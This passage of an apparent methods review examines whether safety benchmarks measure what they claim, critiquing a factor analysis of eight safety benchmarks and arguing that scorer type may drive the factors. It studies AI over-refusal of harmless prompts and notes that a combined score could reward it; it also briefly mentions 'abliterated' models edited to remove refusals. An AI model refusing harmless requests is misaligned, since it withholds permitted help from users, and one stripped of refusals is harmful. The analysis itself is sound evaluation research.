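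All of this work uses statistical methods designed for large groups of people taking fairly short tests, whereas BenchMIRT has over 340 questions for every AI model. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often violate the assumptions of standard estimation methods. Checking predictions against held-out answers provides some protection, because a badly estimated statistical model should predict them poorly.

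### Human questionnaires given to language models

Researchers who give AI models a personality questionnaire can compare the resulting factors with a structure already established in people. In these studies, poor fit has usually led researchers to reject the human constructs as descriptions of the models. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) tested whether answers from OpenAI models follow the Big Five, the five traits commonly used to describe personality. The items loaded more weakly on their factors than in human data, and the factors overlapped more. The study concluded that the answers did not have the expected structure.

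*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared people with three language models. On a 60-item personality questionnaire, the confirmatory model gave an impossible solution for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. Münker (2025) tested six language models on a questionnaire about styles of humor, and none reproduced its four constructs.

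Cronbach's alpha, a simpler statistic that is the usual measure of how consistently a scale's items vary together, would have missed some of these failures because it can be high even when the items have the wrong structure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Dorner and colleagues in which three language models often agreed with opposite statements about themselves. CFI and RMSEA were far from acceptable even where alpha looked good.

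A high similarity score can also be misleading when researchers compare AI models' factors with human ones. The usual score is Tucker's congruence coefficient. For two lists of loadings, a and b, it is

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Congruence is 1 when two patterns of loadings are identical, but also when they differ only in scale, and any two lists of positive loadings tend to have high congruence. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a congruence of 0.97 with the same loadings in reverse order.

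*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) corrected for chance congruence in a study of 37 language models that answered questionnaires as simulated survey respondents. On a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work, average congruence with the human factors was 0.859, but chance alone would produce an average of 0.764. Ten of the models did no better than chance, including one with a congruence of 0.856. The test resembles Hardy and colleagues' use of shuffled labels for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

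*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) split its human sample into random halves and compared them in the same way as it compared people with simulated respondents. The correlations among factors differed by about 0.2 even between the two halves, so a language model whose correlations differ from the human ones by 0.2 has done about as well as anyone could expect.

Although human questionnaires fail on AI models, the models' answers still have structure. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models, and a single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between them. People who did not know the results rated the questionnaire items, and the component's correlation with social desirability was 0.91 in absolute value. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how readily they describe themselves in flattering terms, although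 another property that closely tracks social desirability could produce the same result.

### Comparing the studies

The table covers eight factor studies of benchmark scores. It is not a systematic review, so its counts do not estimate how common each practice is. It omits the eight-benchmark safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which needs closer, separate discussion. An index passes if it meets the usual cutoff, which is 0.95 for both CFI and GFI. A dash means that the study's main results include nothing of that kind.

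| Study | Exact-fit test | Which indices pass | Equivalent models discussed | Rival structures tested | Held-out check | External evidence for factor names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | – | None of CFI, TLI and RMSEA | – | Different numbers of factors | – | Task annotations, model size, instruction tuning |
| Ilić and Gignac | Rejected | CFI, TLI and SRMR, but not RMSEA | – | Second-order, one-factor and two-factor models | – | Model size |
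| Maimon and colleagues | – | – | Rotation only | Six to ten factors, principal components | Scores of 20 AI models | Human preferences, for the average skill score |
| Kearns | Rejected | CFI and SRMR, but not RMSEA | – | Four models with five factors | Scores on omitted subtasks | Model size |
| Hardy and colleagues | – | RMSEA, but not CFI or SRMR | – | Six structures, also with shuffled labels | Individual responses | Model size |
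| Han and colleagues | – | CFI, TLI and GFI for two of ten models, RMSEA for none | – | Ten models from two theories and a clustering | – | – |
| Ai2 | – | – | – | – | Individual responses | – |
| Stewart and colleagues | – | – | – | One to ten dimensions, groupings chosen in advance | Individual responses | – |

Five of the studies report fit indices, and at least one index fails in each. Burnell et al. and Han et al. pointed to their small samples, Ilić and Gignac to correlated errors, and Hardy et al. to the weakness of fixed cutoffs. Kearns preferred a model with a lower AIC. Each reason has some merit, but these researchers at most chose a different model in response to poor fit, and none stopped interpreting factors because of it.

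Held-out checks are the clearest improvement. Five of the six later studies had one, but neither of the two early studies did. The most informative checks also compare the factors with something simpler, such as the plain averages that Maimon and colleagues and Ai2 used. Both reported that the averages did better on some measures, which gives readers a fairer idea of what the factors add. Ai2 also released its trained model, so other researchers can try different interpretations of the two dimensions.

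None of the eight studies makes equivalent models a substantial part of its argument. Maimon and colleagues mention rotation, but second-order models, reversed arrows and networks of direct influence receive little attention.

Evidence for the factors' names is also thin. Most of it is correlations with model size, which could support many different names. The blind ratings in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* are a better approach because the raters did not know which pattern would support which interpretation. Researchers could do the same for safety benchmarks by having people rate how harmful, difficult or ambiguous each prompt is before anyone looks at the loadings.

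## A test case: three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published what they call the largest psychometric analysis of safety evaluations so far. They tested 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They were more careful than most, comparing several criteria for the number of factors, repeating the analysis with a second method, and warning readers not to treat the names as established. Their results therefore give a fair idea of how far a good factor analysis can support a claim about what benchmarks measure.

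### From 5,067 prompts to eight abilities

The AI models range from about 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters and include commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model gave one response to each prompt, and the researchers scored it with the benchmark's prescribed method. They removed prompts on which every model had the same result, which left 5,067 prompts. The table lists the benchmarks by factor.

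| Benchmark | What the paper says it tests | Scorer | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language-model judge | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harm refusal | Language-model judge | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language-model judge | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
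| AdvBench | Harm refusal | String matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | 200 | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity scorer | 817 | Truthfulness |

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether AI models still refuse harmful requests when the requests are written in unusual styles. String matching looks for fixed phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". The similarity scorer, BLEURT-20, is a trained program that rates how closely a response resembles a reference answer.

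The researchers fitted the two-parameter IRT equation to each of the eight benchmarks separately, which gave every AI model one estimated ability per benchmark. Only 134 AI models had a valid score on every remaining item, so the exploratory factor analysis used a table with 134 rows and 8 columns.

Estimating thousands of item parameters from so few AI models is difficult, and Jiang and colleagues warn about this use of IRT. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their estimates by splitting the AI models into two halves. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised this to 68%.

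They argue that any remaining error in the eight abilities makes the benchmarks look less related than they are, so the reported correlations are conservative. This is true if the errors are independent across benchmarks. But if one type of scorer makes the same mistakes on two benchmarks, those mistakes can raise the correlation between them.

### Choosing three factors

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight estimated abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. In their online summary of the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead describe the 77% as variation "across all the items". The third factor adds 8 percentage points, equal to about two thirds of the variance in a single benchmark.

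The one-factor model fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, so the third factor removed about three quarters of the remaining misfit. RMSEA improved with each added factor but never reached 0.06. The researchers reasonably call this a known limitation of RMSEA with few indicators, but their case for good fit therefore depends on CFI.

They also used parallel analysis, which compares the real data with random numbers. Each factor has an eigenvalue, a measure of how much variance it accounts for, and random data produce some fairly large eigenvalues by chance. Parallel analysis therefore retains a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the eigenvalues at the same rank in random datasets. The version that matched the researchers' method of factor analysis retained three factors, while a version based on principal components retained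 two.

Finally, they fitted IRT models with one to four latent variables directly to the individual responses, without first estimating an ability for each benchmark. The criteria they used, in both stages, point to different numbers of factors:

| Criterion | Data | Number of factors favored |
|---|---|---|
| CFI of at least 0.95 | Eight abilities | Three |
| RMSEA of at most 0.06 | Eight abilities | None of the numbers tried |
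| Parallel analysis, matched version | Eight abilities | Three |
| Parallel analysis, principal components | Eight abilities | Two |
| BIC | Individual responses | Two |
| AIC | Individual responses | Four, the most tried |
| Prediction of held-out AI models | Individual responses | Four, the most tried |

For the last row, the researchers left out a fifth of the AI models at a time and calculated how probable the omitted models' responses were under each statistical model. The logarithm of that probability rose by 14,718 with a second dimension, by 6,794 with a third and by 2,286 with a fourth. They interpret the shrinking gains as support for at least two dimensions, with a modest contribution from a third. That is fair, although prediction was still improving when they stopped at four. The factor analysis of eight abilities could not have supported five factors, because these would need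 38 parameters to match only 36 variances and covariances.

Related AI models make the third factor less certain. Seven developers supplied 122 of the 192 AI models, including 36 from Alibaba, and the list contains both GPT-4o mini and a dated version of GPT-4o mini. Parallel analysis compares the real data with random data whose rows are independent. Random data with fewer independent rows would produce larger eigenvalues by chance, so the third factor would have to pass a higher threshold. Related models also make prediction easier, since a held-out Qwen model will usually have other Qwen models in the data used for fitting.

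In the study of safety tests for AI agents described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the first component accounted for 41% of the variance when they used ranks instead of raw scores. But parallel analysis retained no factor, so they declined to infer a safety factor.

### Two factors with two benchmarks each

A model with three factors leaves 7 degrees of freedom, and two of the factors rest on especially little data, with only two benchmarks each. Truthfulness consists of TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, whose abilities correlate at 0.52. Contextual harm consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC, whose abilities correlate at 0.58.

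If only two benchmarks depend on a factor, both loadings have to be estimated from a single correlation, which equals their product. For truthfulness, a product of 0.52 could come from loadings of 0.72 and 0.72, 0.95 and 0.55, or 0.55 and 0.95, and an exploratory analysis could not distinguish these pairs. The factor might be almost identical to what TruthfulQA measures, or it might be closer to what Do-Not-Answer measures, and a name that suits one case could be badly wrong in the other. Loadings on more benchmarks would help to settle this, but the factor would then no longer be specific to these two.

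The refusal factor has a firmer basis. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard lie between −0.67 and −0.77. If researchers dropped any one of its four benchmarks, three would remain to define the factor.

### Correlations that the three groups cannot explain

The paper reports a correlation of −0.56 between AHB, which belongs to the refusal strictness factor, and TruthfulQA, which belongs to the truthfulness factor. These two factors correlate at only 0.01. If each benchmark depended only on its own factor, the correlation between the benchmarks would be the product of their loadings and 0.01, which cannot exceed 0.01 in magnitude. The three groups therefore do not explain the strong negative correlation between these benchmarks.

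A gap of that size would make it hard for the model to reach a CFI of 0.97. Almost certainly, then, at least one of the benchmarks also loads on another factor. For example, suppose AHB loads 0.7 on refusal strictness and −0.4 on truthfulness, while TruthfulQA loads 0.8 on truthfulness and −0.35 on refusal strictness. The implied correlation is then

(0.7 × −0.35) + (−0.4 × 0.8) + 0.01 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.35) = −0.56

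Many other combinations would work, including some that involve contextual harm. The paper lists which benchmarks belong to each factor but does not report the 24 loadings, so readers cannot see which combination the analysis produced. Rotating the factors differently would also change the loadings and factor correlations without changing the fit.

TruthfulQA correlates more strongly with AHB (−0.56) than with Do-Not-Answer (0.52), its partner in the truthfulness factor. If the factor were truthfulness, AI models that resist harmful requests in unusual styles would tend to be less truthful. That is possible, but general capability could also explain the negative correlation. More capable AI models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA, and they may also be better at understanding and then fulfilling harmful requests in an obscure style.

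OR-Bench-Hard presents a similar problem. The refusal strictness and contextual harm factors correlate at 0.65. If each benchmark depended on one factor and AdvBench and Health-ORSC had equal loadings, OR-Bench-Hard should correlate with both at roughly −0.38. Yet Fonseca Rivera and colleagues defend contextual harm as a separate factor partly by arguing that AdvBench and Health-ORSC lack the trade-off with over-refusal found in the other refusal benchmarks. If the two benchmarks do lack that trade-off, OR-Bench-Hard probably loads on contextual harm as well.

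The researchers could test the grouping directly with a confirmatory model that lets each benchmark load only on its listed factor. The correlation of −0.56 is good reason to expect that model to fail.

### Factors that coincide with scorers

The table of benchmarks suggests that the three factors may reflect how the benchmarks are scored, an interpretation the paper does not consider. All four refusal strictness benchmarks use a language model as judge. Both contextual harm benchmarks use string matching. The two truthfulness benchmarks use a classifier and a similarity measure.

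The factors match the paper's own descriptions of content less well. The paper labels five benchmarks as tests of harm refusal, but the factor analysis spreads them over all three factors. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB are in one factor, AdvBench is in another, and Do-Not-Answer is in the third with TruthfulQA.

There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into a group of four and two pairs, and only one puts the language-model judges together and the string matchers together. But the evidence for the scorer interpretation is weaker than 210 to 1, because anyone who looks through a table for patterns after seeing the result has a good chance of finding one. Designers also choose scorers to suit their prompts, so content and scoring method would overlap even if only content mattered.

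If the scorers produced the three factors, those would be method factors. Campbell and Fiske proposed a check for method factors in 1959, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell apply it to AI benchmarks. The check requires scores for the same property from different methods to correlate more strongly than scores for different properties from the same method.

The three-factor solution appears to fail this check for AdvBench. AdvBench and HarmBench both test harm refusal but use different scorers. AdvBench correlates at 0.58 with Health-ORSC, which has a different content label but the same type of scorer. Its correlation with HarmBench would be lower, at about 0.76 × 0.65 × 0.94 = 0.46. This assumes that AdvBench and Health-ORSC have equal loadings of about 0.76, that HarmBench has a loading of 0.94, that the two factors correlate at 0.65, and that none of the three benchmarks loads on another factor.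 The estimate is rough because some loadings probably do cross between factors.

A habit of using stock refusal phrases could produce a factor like this. Suppose two AI models both decline to explain how to make a poison. One writes "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The other warns about the danger and gives the number of a poison control centre, but uses no stock phrase. A language-model judge would probably pass both, while a string matcher would pass only the model that apologised. An AI model's phrasing would therefore affect its scores on every benchmark that uses string matching.

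Suppose AI models differ in how readily they refuse, r, and independently in how often they use stock phrases, s:

HarmBench = 0.94r + e₁

AdvBench = 0.49r + 0.58s + e₂

Health-ORSC = 0.49r + 0.58s + e₃

AdvBench and Health-ORSC then correlate at 0.49² + 0.58² = 0.58, as reported. The part they have in common correlates with r at 0.49 ÷ √0.58, or about 0.65, the reported correlation between contextual harm and refusal strictness. The coefficients could be chosen to match those two numbers, so the agreement is no evidence that the habit exists. It does show that the reported values are compatible with a third factor that reflects a mixture of refusal and phrasing and has nothing to do with context or kinds of harm. Renaming the three factors "language-model judge", "string matching" and "other scorers" would leave CFI at 0.97.

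A factor analysis of a single benchmark cannot reveal such an effect if all its items use the same scorer. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor in MultiJail, a multilingual safety benchmark, and concluded that AI models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. But any influence of a common scorer would have strengthened the same factor. The paper also cites better evidence for a shared mechanism, from research in which refusal depended on a single direction in a model's internal activity.

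### What "contextual harm" contains

Health-ORSC is a puzzling member of a factor about harm because its source benchmark consists of harmless prompts. To build *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,306 harmful health-related requests and had a language model rewrite them as requests that only look harmful. They kept the 31,920 rewritten prompts that at least four of seven moderation models classified as not harmful. The benchmark measures how often AI models refuse these prompts, using keywords to detect refusals.

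Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 200 Health-ORSC items but do not say which ones or whether a refusal counted as a pass. They write that a higher ability always means better performance by the benchmark's own standard. For harmless prompts, better performance should mean answering.

On that reading, the correlation of 0.58 with AdvBench is surprising, because it would mean that AI models that refuse more harmful requests are also better at answering harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues found almost the opposite among 30 AI models, since hardly any often refused harmful prompts but rarely refused harmless ones. OpenAI's models refused the most harmful prompts but also refused most of the hardest harmless ones.

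If a refusal counted as a pass instead, the correlation would be easy to explain, because both benchmarks would count the same phrases as passes. The correlation would also be unsurprising if the 200 items came from the original harmful requests, but then both benchmarks would just test whether a model refuses harmful requests. None of these possibilities makes "contextual harm" a good description of what AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, has in common with Health-ORSC.

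Zhang and colleagues also describe a change in AI training that could strengthen an effect of phrasing. Some developers now prefer "safe completion", in which an AI model gives general, safe guidance instead of a flat refusal. A string matcher may fail to distinguish such a response from full compliance. If refusals counted as passes, models trained this way would then score lower on both string-matched benchmarks, even when their responses were safe.

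### Evidence for the content interpretation

The best evidence that refusal strictness reflects how AI models behave is that OR-Bench-Hard has strongly negative correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. We would expect this if some AI models refuse more of everything, since refusing improves the score on harmful requests and lowers it on harmless ones. If language-model judges simply favored some models, perhaps for their long or polished answers, those models would score high on all four benchmarks, and the correlations would be positive.

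A more specific bias could still produce the negative sign. If judges disagree with human readers about whether a cautious, partial answer is a refusal, AI models that often give such answers would gain on HarmBench and lose on OR-Bench-Hard, or the reverse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that a lenient judge affects HarmBench. Adding a minimum chance of passing each item improved AIC only on this benchmark, and they suggest that leniency on some items could create such a minimum.

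But the trade-off also appears with other prompts and scoring methods. Zhang and colleagues observed it with keyword matching. They also report that *OR-Bench* (2024), which tested 32 AI models, found a rank correlation of 0.878 between safety and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues found that refusal and over-refusal scores moved in opposite directions. Within the eight-benchmark study, SORRY-Bench uses a specially trained judge and its own prompts, yet ranks AI models in nearly the same order as HarmBench. A real difference in how readily AI models refuse explains these results more simply than matching biases in several scorers.

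Ai2's analysis of WildJailbreak, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless prompts, is a partial exception. Results on the harmful prompts were more closely associated with Ai2's safety dimension, and results on the harmless ones with general reasoning. Over-refusal may therefore not always be the reverse of refusal strictness. A model also needs some skill to recognise that an alarming request is harmless.

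Content could also explain why AdvBench separates from HarmBench. AdvBench's requests are so direct that an AI model may not need to be especially strict to refuse them, which would explain why refusing them has little connection with over-refusal. But this does not explain why Health-ORSC, with its ambiguous health questions, would belong to the same factor as AdvBench.

The scorer interpretation is weakest for the truthfulness factor. Its two benchmarks are scored by a classifier and a similarity measure, which have no obvious bias in common and differ greatly in stability. When the researchers collected new responses from the same AI models, the results changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items and 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. The name "truthfulness" also has little support, because Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a responsible AI model should decline. Scores on both benchmarks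 might depend on general capability, or the factor might mainly reflect one of the benchmarks.

Refusal strictness is therefore probably a reasonable name, and most of the evidence for it comes from the signs of the correlations and from other studies. Contextual harm looks more like an effect of string matching, although the uncertainty about Health-ORSC makes this hard to judge. Neither interpretation is convincing for truthfulness. All three factors come from the same solution, so its CFI can't show which of them are named correctly.

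### Rescoring the same responses

Each benchmark has only one scorer, so further analysis of the eight abilities cannot separate content from scoring. Researchers could separate the two by scoring the same responses with every scorer that can sensibly handle them, which would vary the scoring while keeping the AI models' behaviour fixed.

Researchers could test whether content or string matching explains the pairing of AdvBench and Health-ORSC by having a language model judge both. If content produced the factors, the two should still pair, but if string matching produced the pair, AdvBench should join HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Researchers could also score OR-Bench-Hard by string matching, which should bring it closer to AdvBench and Health-ORSC if phrasing matters. They would first have to establish whether Health-ORSC rewards refusing or answering, because the sign of that relationship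 would depend on it.

Not every scoring method would work on every benchmark. BLEURT-20 needs reference answers, which most refusal benchmarks lack, and matching refusal phrases does not show whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true. But a language model could judge responses to all eight benchmarks, and a string matcher could score all of them except TruthfulQA. Even rescoring only AdvBench and Health-ORSC with a language-model judge would be informative. This would involve 96,480 responses (134 AI models on 720 items), all of which the researchers have already collected.

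Much of the material is becoming available. Joshua Fonseca Rivera's Hugging Face profile shows a submission to OpenEval, a shared collection, containing responses and judge scores from 192 AI models on seven of the benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a table of results for 26 AI models, is scored by matching refusal phrases, but the lab keeps the original responses so that others can grade them with a language-model judge. OR-Bench therefore already exists with two types of scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell fully crossed scorers with prompts on five other benchmarks, and changing the scorer tended to alter results more than changing the prompts did.

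### The researchers' caveats and main conclusion

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They call the factor names summaries of loading patterns, and write that consequential safety claims need both convergent evidence (agreement with other measures of the same property) and predictive evidence (successful prediction of behaviour outside the benchmark). They also concede that they cannot cleanly decide between two and three dimensions. In their online summary, they say that they interpreted the factors from the benchmarks' content, that they "eyeballed carefully" the loadings, and that the names could use more validation.

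Their main conclusion is that the eight benchmarks do not measure a single safety ability. The evidence for this is much stronger than for the names given to the factors. A single factor fit the data very poorly, every criterion in both stages favored at least two dimensions or had no acceptable solution, and some benchmarks rank AI models in nearly opposite orders. The average correlation among all eight is only 0.10.

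The scorer interpretation somewhat weakens even this conclusion. In the invented example with stock phrases, AI models differ in only one safety-related disposition, and the scoring method creates the extra dimension. The data firmly support the claim that one number cannot summarise these eight scores, but they give weaker support to the claim that AI models differ in two or more kinds of safety.

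The firmer claim is useful to anyone who averages benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard into one score, then tried to recover the resulting ranking from 25 well-chosen items. The recovered ranking correlated with the full one at 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, the correlation rose to 0.96, because the three benchmarks no longer cancelled one another out.

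The reversed average measures strictness more consistently, but it also rises when an AI model refuses harmless requests, so a developer who used it as a safety score would be rewarding over-refusal. The researchers therefore recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score, because the correlations don't determine how much over-refusal to accept in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

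## Evidence that can support a claim about what a benchmark measures

Psychologists and educators have had to justify their tests for much longer than AI researchers have. Their main reference is AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement. As Sireci and Benítez (2023) explain in *Evidence for Test Validation*, the *Standards* treat validity as a matter of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of the scores. They list five sources of evidence:

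- test content, meaning whether the items represent the construct
- response processes, meaning how test-takers arrive at their answers
- internal structure, meaning how the items relate to one another
- relations to other variables, such as other tests, later behaviour or an experimental treatment
- the consequences of testing

Model fit is evidence about internal structure, so even an excellent fit is only part of one of the five sources of evidence. It may also leave much about that structure unresolved. Sireci and Benítez describe a 2022 study of a test of "computational thinking" in which three competing structures all fitted adequately. The researchers chose among them using the loadings, which suggested a single dimension. The other four sources can add information that the covariances among benchmark scores don't contain.

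### Coverage of the construct

To collect evidence about content, researchers define the construct, divide it into parts, and ask experts how well each item represents its part. When the developers of an adult reading test in Massachusetts did this, teachers gave 73% of the items a median rating of at least 4 out of 6. The developers marked the rest for revision or removal.

Reviewers who read a benchmark's content can find gaps and irrelevant items that no fit statistic could reveal. For example, anyone who reads the prompts in HarmBench can see that its copyright requests differ from requests for help with a crime.

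AI benchmarks often lack the clear definition that such a review needs, and their designers tend to choose items for convenience. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined, about 43% reused material from earlier benchmarks, 12% took all their items from readily available datasets, and only 17% used any random sampling. Fewer than 10% included complete real-world tasks.

Reused items can have hidden restrictions. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

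The main gap in safety benchmarks is in the kinds of risk they cover. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 benchmarks tested only known risks with predefined prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers had already anticipated, and only two looked for unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 benchmarks stated which risks they left out.

The benchmark AIR 2024 shows how designers can better check which risks a benchmark covers. Its designers built a list of risks from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, then checked three earlier benchmarks against it. The most comprehensive one covered 71% of the detailed risk categories, and its omissions included discrimination against protected groups. But AIR 2024 uses only single-turn prompts, and a list drawn from regulations will miss risks that regulators have not thought of.

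Good coverage also doesn't guarantee that the scores depend on the construct. A benchmark could contain a perfect sample of harmful requests and still give AI models higher scores for apologising in particular words.

### How AI models arrive at their responses

Researchers often study people's response processes by interviewing them about their answers. Sireci and Benítez describe a quality-of-life questionnaire in which Spanish and Dutch participants rated how important family was to them. Interviews showed that the Spanish participants thought of their extended families, while the Dutch word *gezin* refers only to the nuclear family. The two groups had answered different questions, so their ratings were not comparable.

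Interviews are less useful with AI models, because a model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced that answer. Researchers can instead examine errors, vary the prompts, and test the other skills an item requires. Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether failures correlate with something the benchmark was not meant to measure. For example, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, its designers can test separately whether the models can follow that format.

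Desai and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to explain an odd result for DecodingTrust-Fair, a bias benchmark. In this benchmark, an AI model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their race, gender, age and education. The score depends on how much the predictions differ between demographic groups. A model with more knowledge of actual income inequality may predict larger differences and therefore look more biased. Consistent with this, the benchmark's correlations with knowledge benchmarks, ignoring sign, were on average 0.14 stronger than its correlations with other bias benchmarks.

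This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the correlations. They could test it by giving every model the relevant income statistics in the prompt. If differences in knowledge caused the differences in score, the scores should then move closer together.

### Different methods for the same property

Campbell and Fiske's check for method factors is part of a broader approach, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure several properties with several methods. They check whether different methods agree on the same property (convergent validity) and whether measures of different properties can be told apart (discriminant validity). The reading test from Massachusetts had a companion test in mathematics, and 178 students also took another exam in both subjects. The two reading scores correlated at 0.73 and the two mathematics scores at 0.67,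 while correlations between reading and mathematics ranged from 0.45 to 0.50. The students' reading scores therefore reflected something more specific than being good at exams.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the method to five safety benchmarks, all of which take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. The benchmarks define an unsafe response very differently:

| Benchmark | Judge | What raises the unsafe score | Average with the benchmark's own prompts |
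|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | The response raises an ethical concern | 57% unsafe |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | The response complies with a request that violates policy | 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | The response contains specific harmful details | 20% unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | The response is specific and convincing, not a refusal | 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
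| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | The response gives some kind of answer | 97% unsafe |

The 13 open models in the study were four ordinary chat models, six fine-tunes and three "abliterated" models, altered to remove refusals. Because all five scorers graded the same responses, differences between scorers could not come from the models' behaviour.

The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive rather than conclusive.

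They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models within each harm category. The first column of numbers below gives the average correlation between different benchmarks on the same category. The second gives the average correlation between that category and others within the same benchmark. A category passes Campbell and Fiske's test if the first number is higher.

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
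|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories pass and six fail, but only the last three results are clear. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, so a difference of 0.03 is too small to support conclusions, even when correlations are averaged over several pairs of benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the analysis as exploratory.

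There is little evidence that even the categories that pass are distinct. A model's rank on fraud correlates almost as strongly with its ranks on other harms as with its rank on fraud in another benchmark. One reason may be the abliterated models, which are likely to do badly in most categories and so strengthen every correlation. Three of the five benchmarks also share a judge model, which could make them agree for reasons unrelated to harm.

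The failures for hate, political campaigning and privacy are more informative. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases. Some asked how surveillance cameras could be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only usable instructions. A company claiming that its model protects privacy could therefore find support in one benchmark and not in another. But the two benchmarks might contain different prompts under the same label, so the low correlation doesn't show that either is invalid.

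Desai and colleagues similarly found that a shared score format predicts correlations between benchmarks better than a shared concept does (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138, respectively). In their data, race and gender rankings from the same bias benchmark were also more alike than gender rankings from two different bias benchmarks.

The method can also support a benchmark's label. OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The average correlations differed by 0.52 to 0.62, so general capability does not explain OR-Bench scores well. But over-refusal benchmarks would still correlate with one another if they all contained the same error about which requests are harmless.

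### Training models to differ in one property

AI researchers can test quite directly whether a benchmark meets the causal definition of validity, because they can retrain a model to change the property the benchmark is meant to measure and then check whether the score changes too.

Suppose researchers make three copies of an AI model. They train the first to refuse more harmful requests, the second to use stock apologies in refusals it would have given anyway, and the third on the same amount of unrelated text. All three copies have the same size and developer and nearly the same history, so these cannot explain differences among them.

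If a benchmark measures refusal, its score should rise for the first copy and stay about the same for the other two. A rise for the second copy would mean that phrasing affects the score. The researchers should also test all three copies on truthfulness, over-refusal and mathematics. If the first copy's refusal score rose from 70% to 90% while its mathematics score stayed the same, general capability would be a poor explanation for the increase. If its TruthfulQA score fell by ten points, either the training changed more than refusal or TruthfulQA partly measures refusal.

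The abliterated models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study come close to such an experiment. Abliteration typically edits a model's parameters to remove an internal direction associated with refusal. Two of the three abliterated models ranked among the four least safe of the 13 models under every combination of prompts and scorers in the ranking analysis, as we would expect if the benchmarks respond to refusal. But the study did not test whether the models' truthfulness, over-refusal or general capability had also changed, so it can't show that only the matching scores moved.

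The effect of changing the scorer on unsafe rates, relative to the effect of changing the prompts, was largest for the abliterated models and the models fine-tuned for a specific field. Researchers could therefore agree that an intervention had made a model less safe but disagree about how much.

An experiment can show that training raised a benchmark score without showing what the score measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes internal validity (whether a treatment caused a difference) from construct validity (whether the outcome measures what researchers say it does). For example, training on prompts that resemble those in a benchmark might raise a model's score without making it any more likely to refuse other harmful requests.

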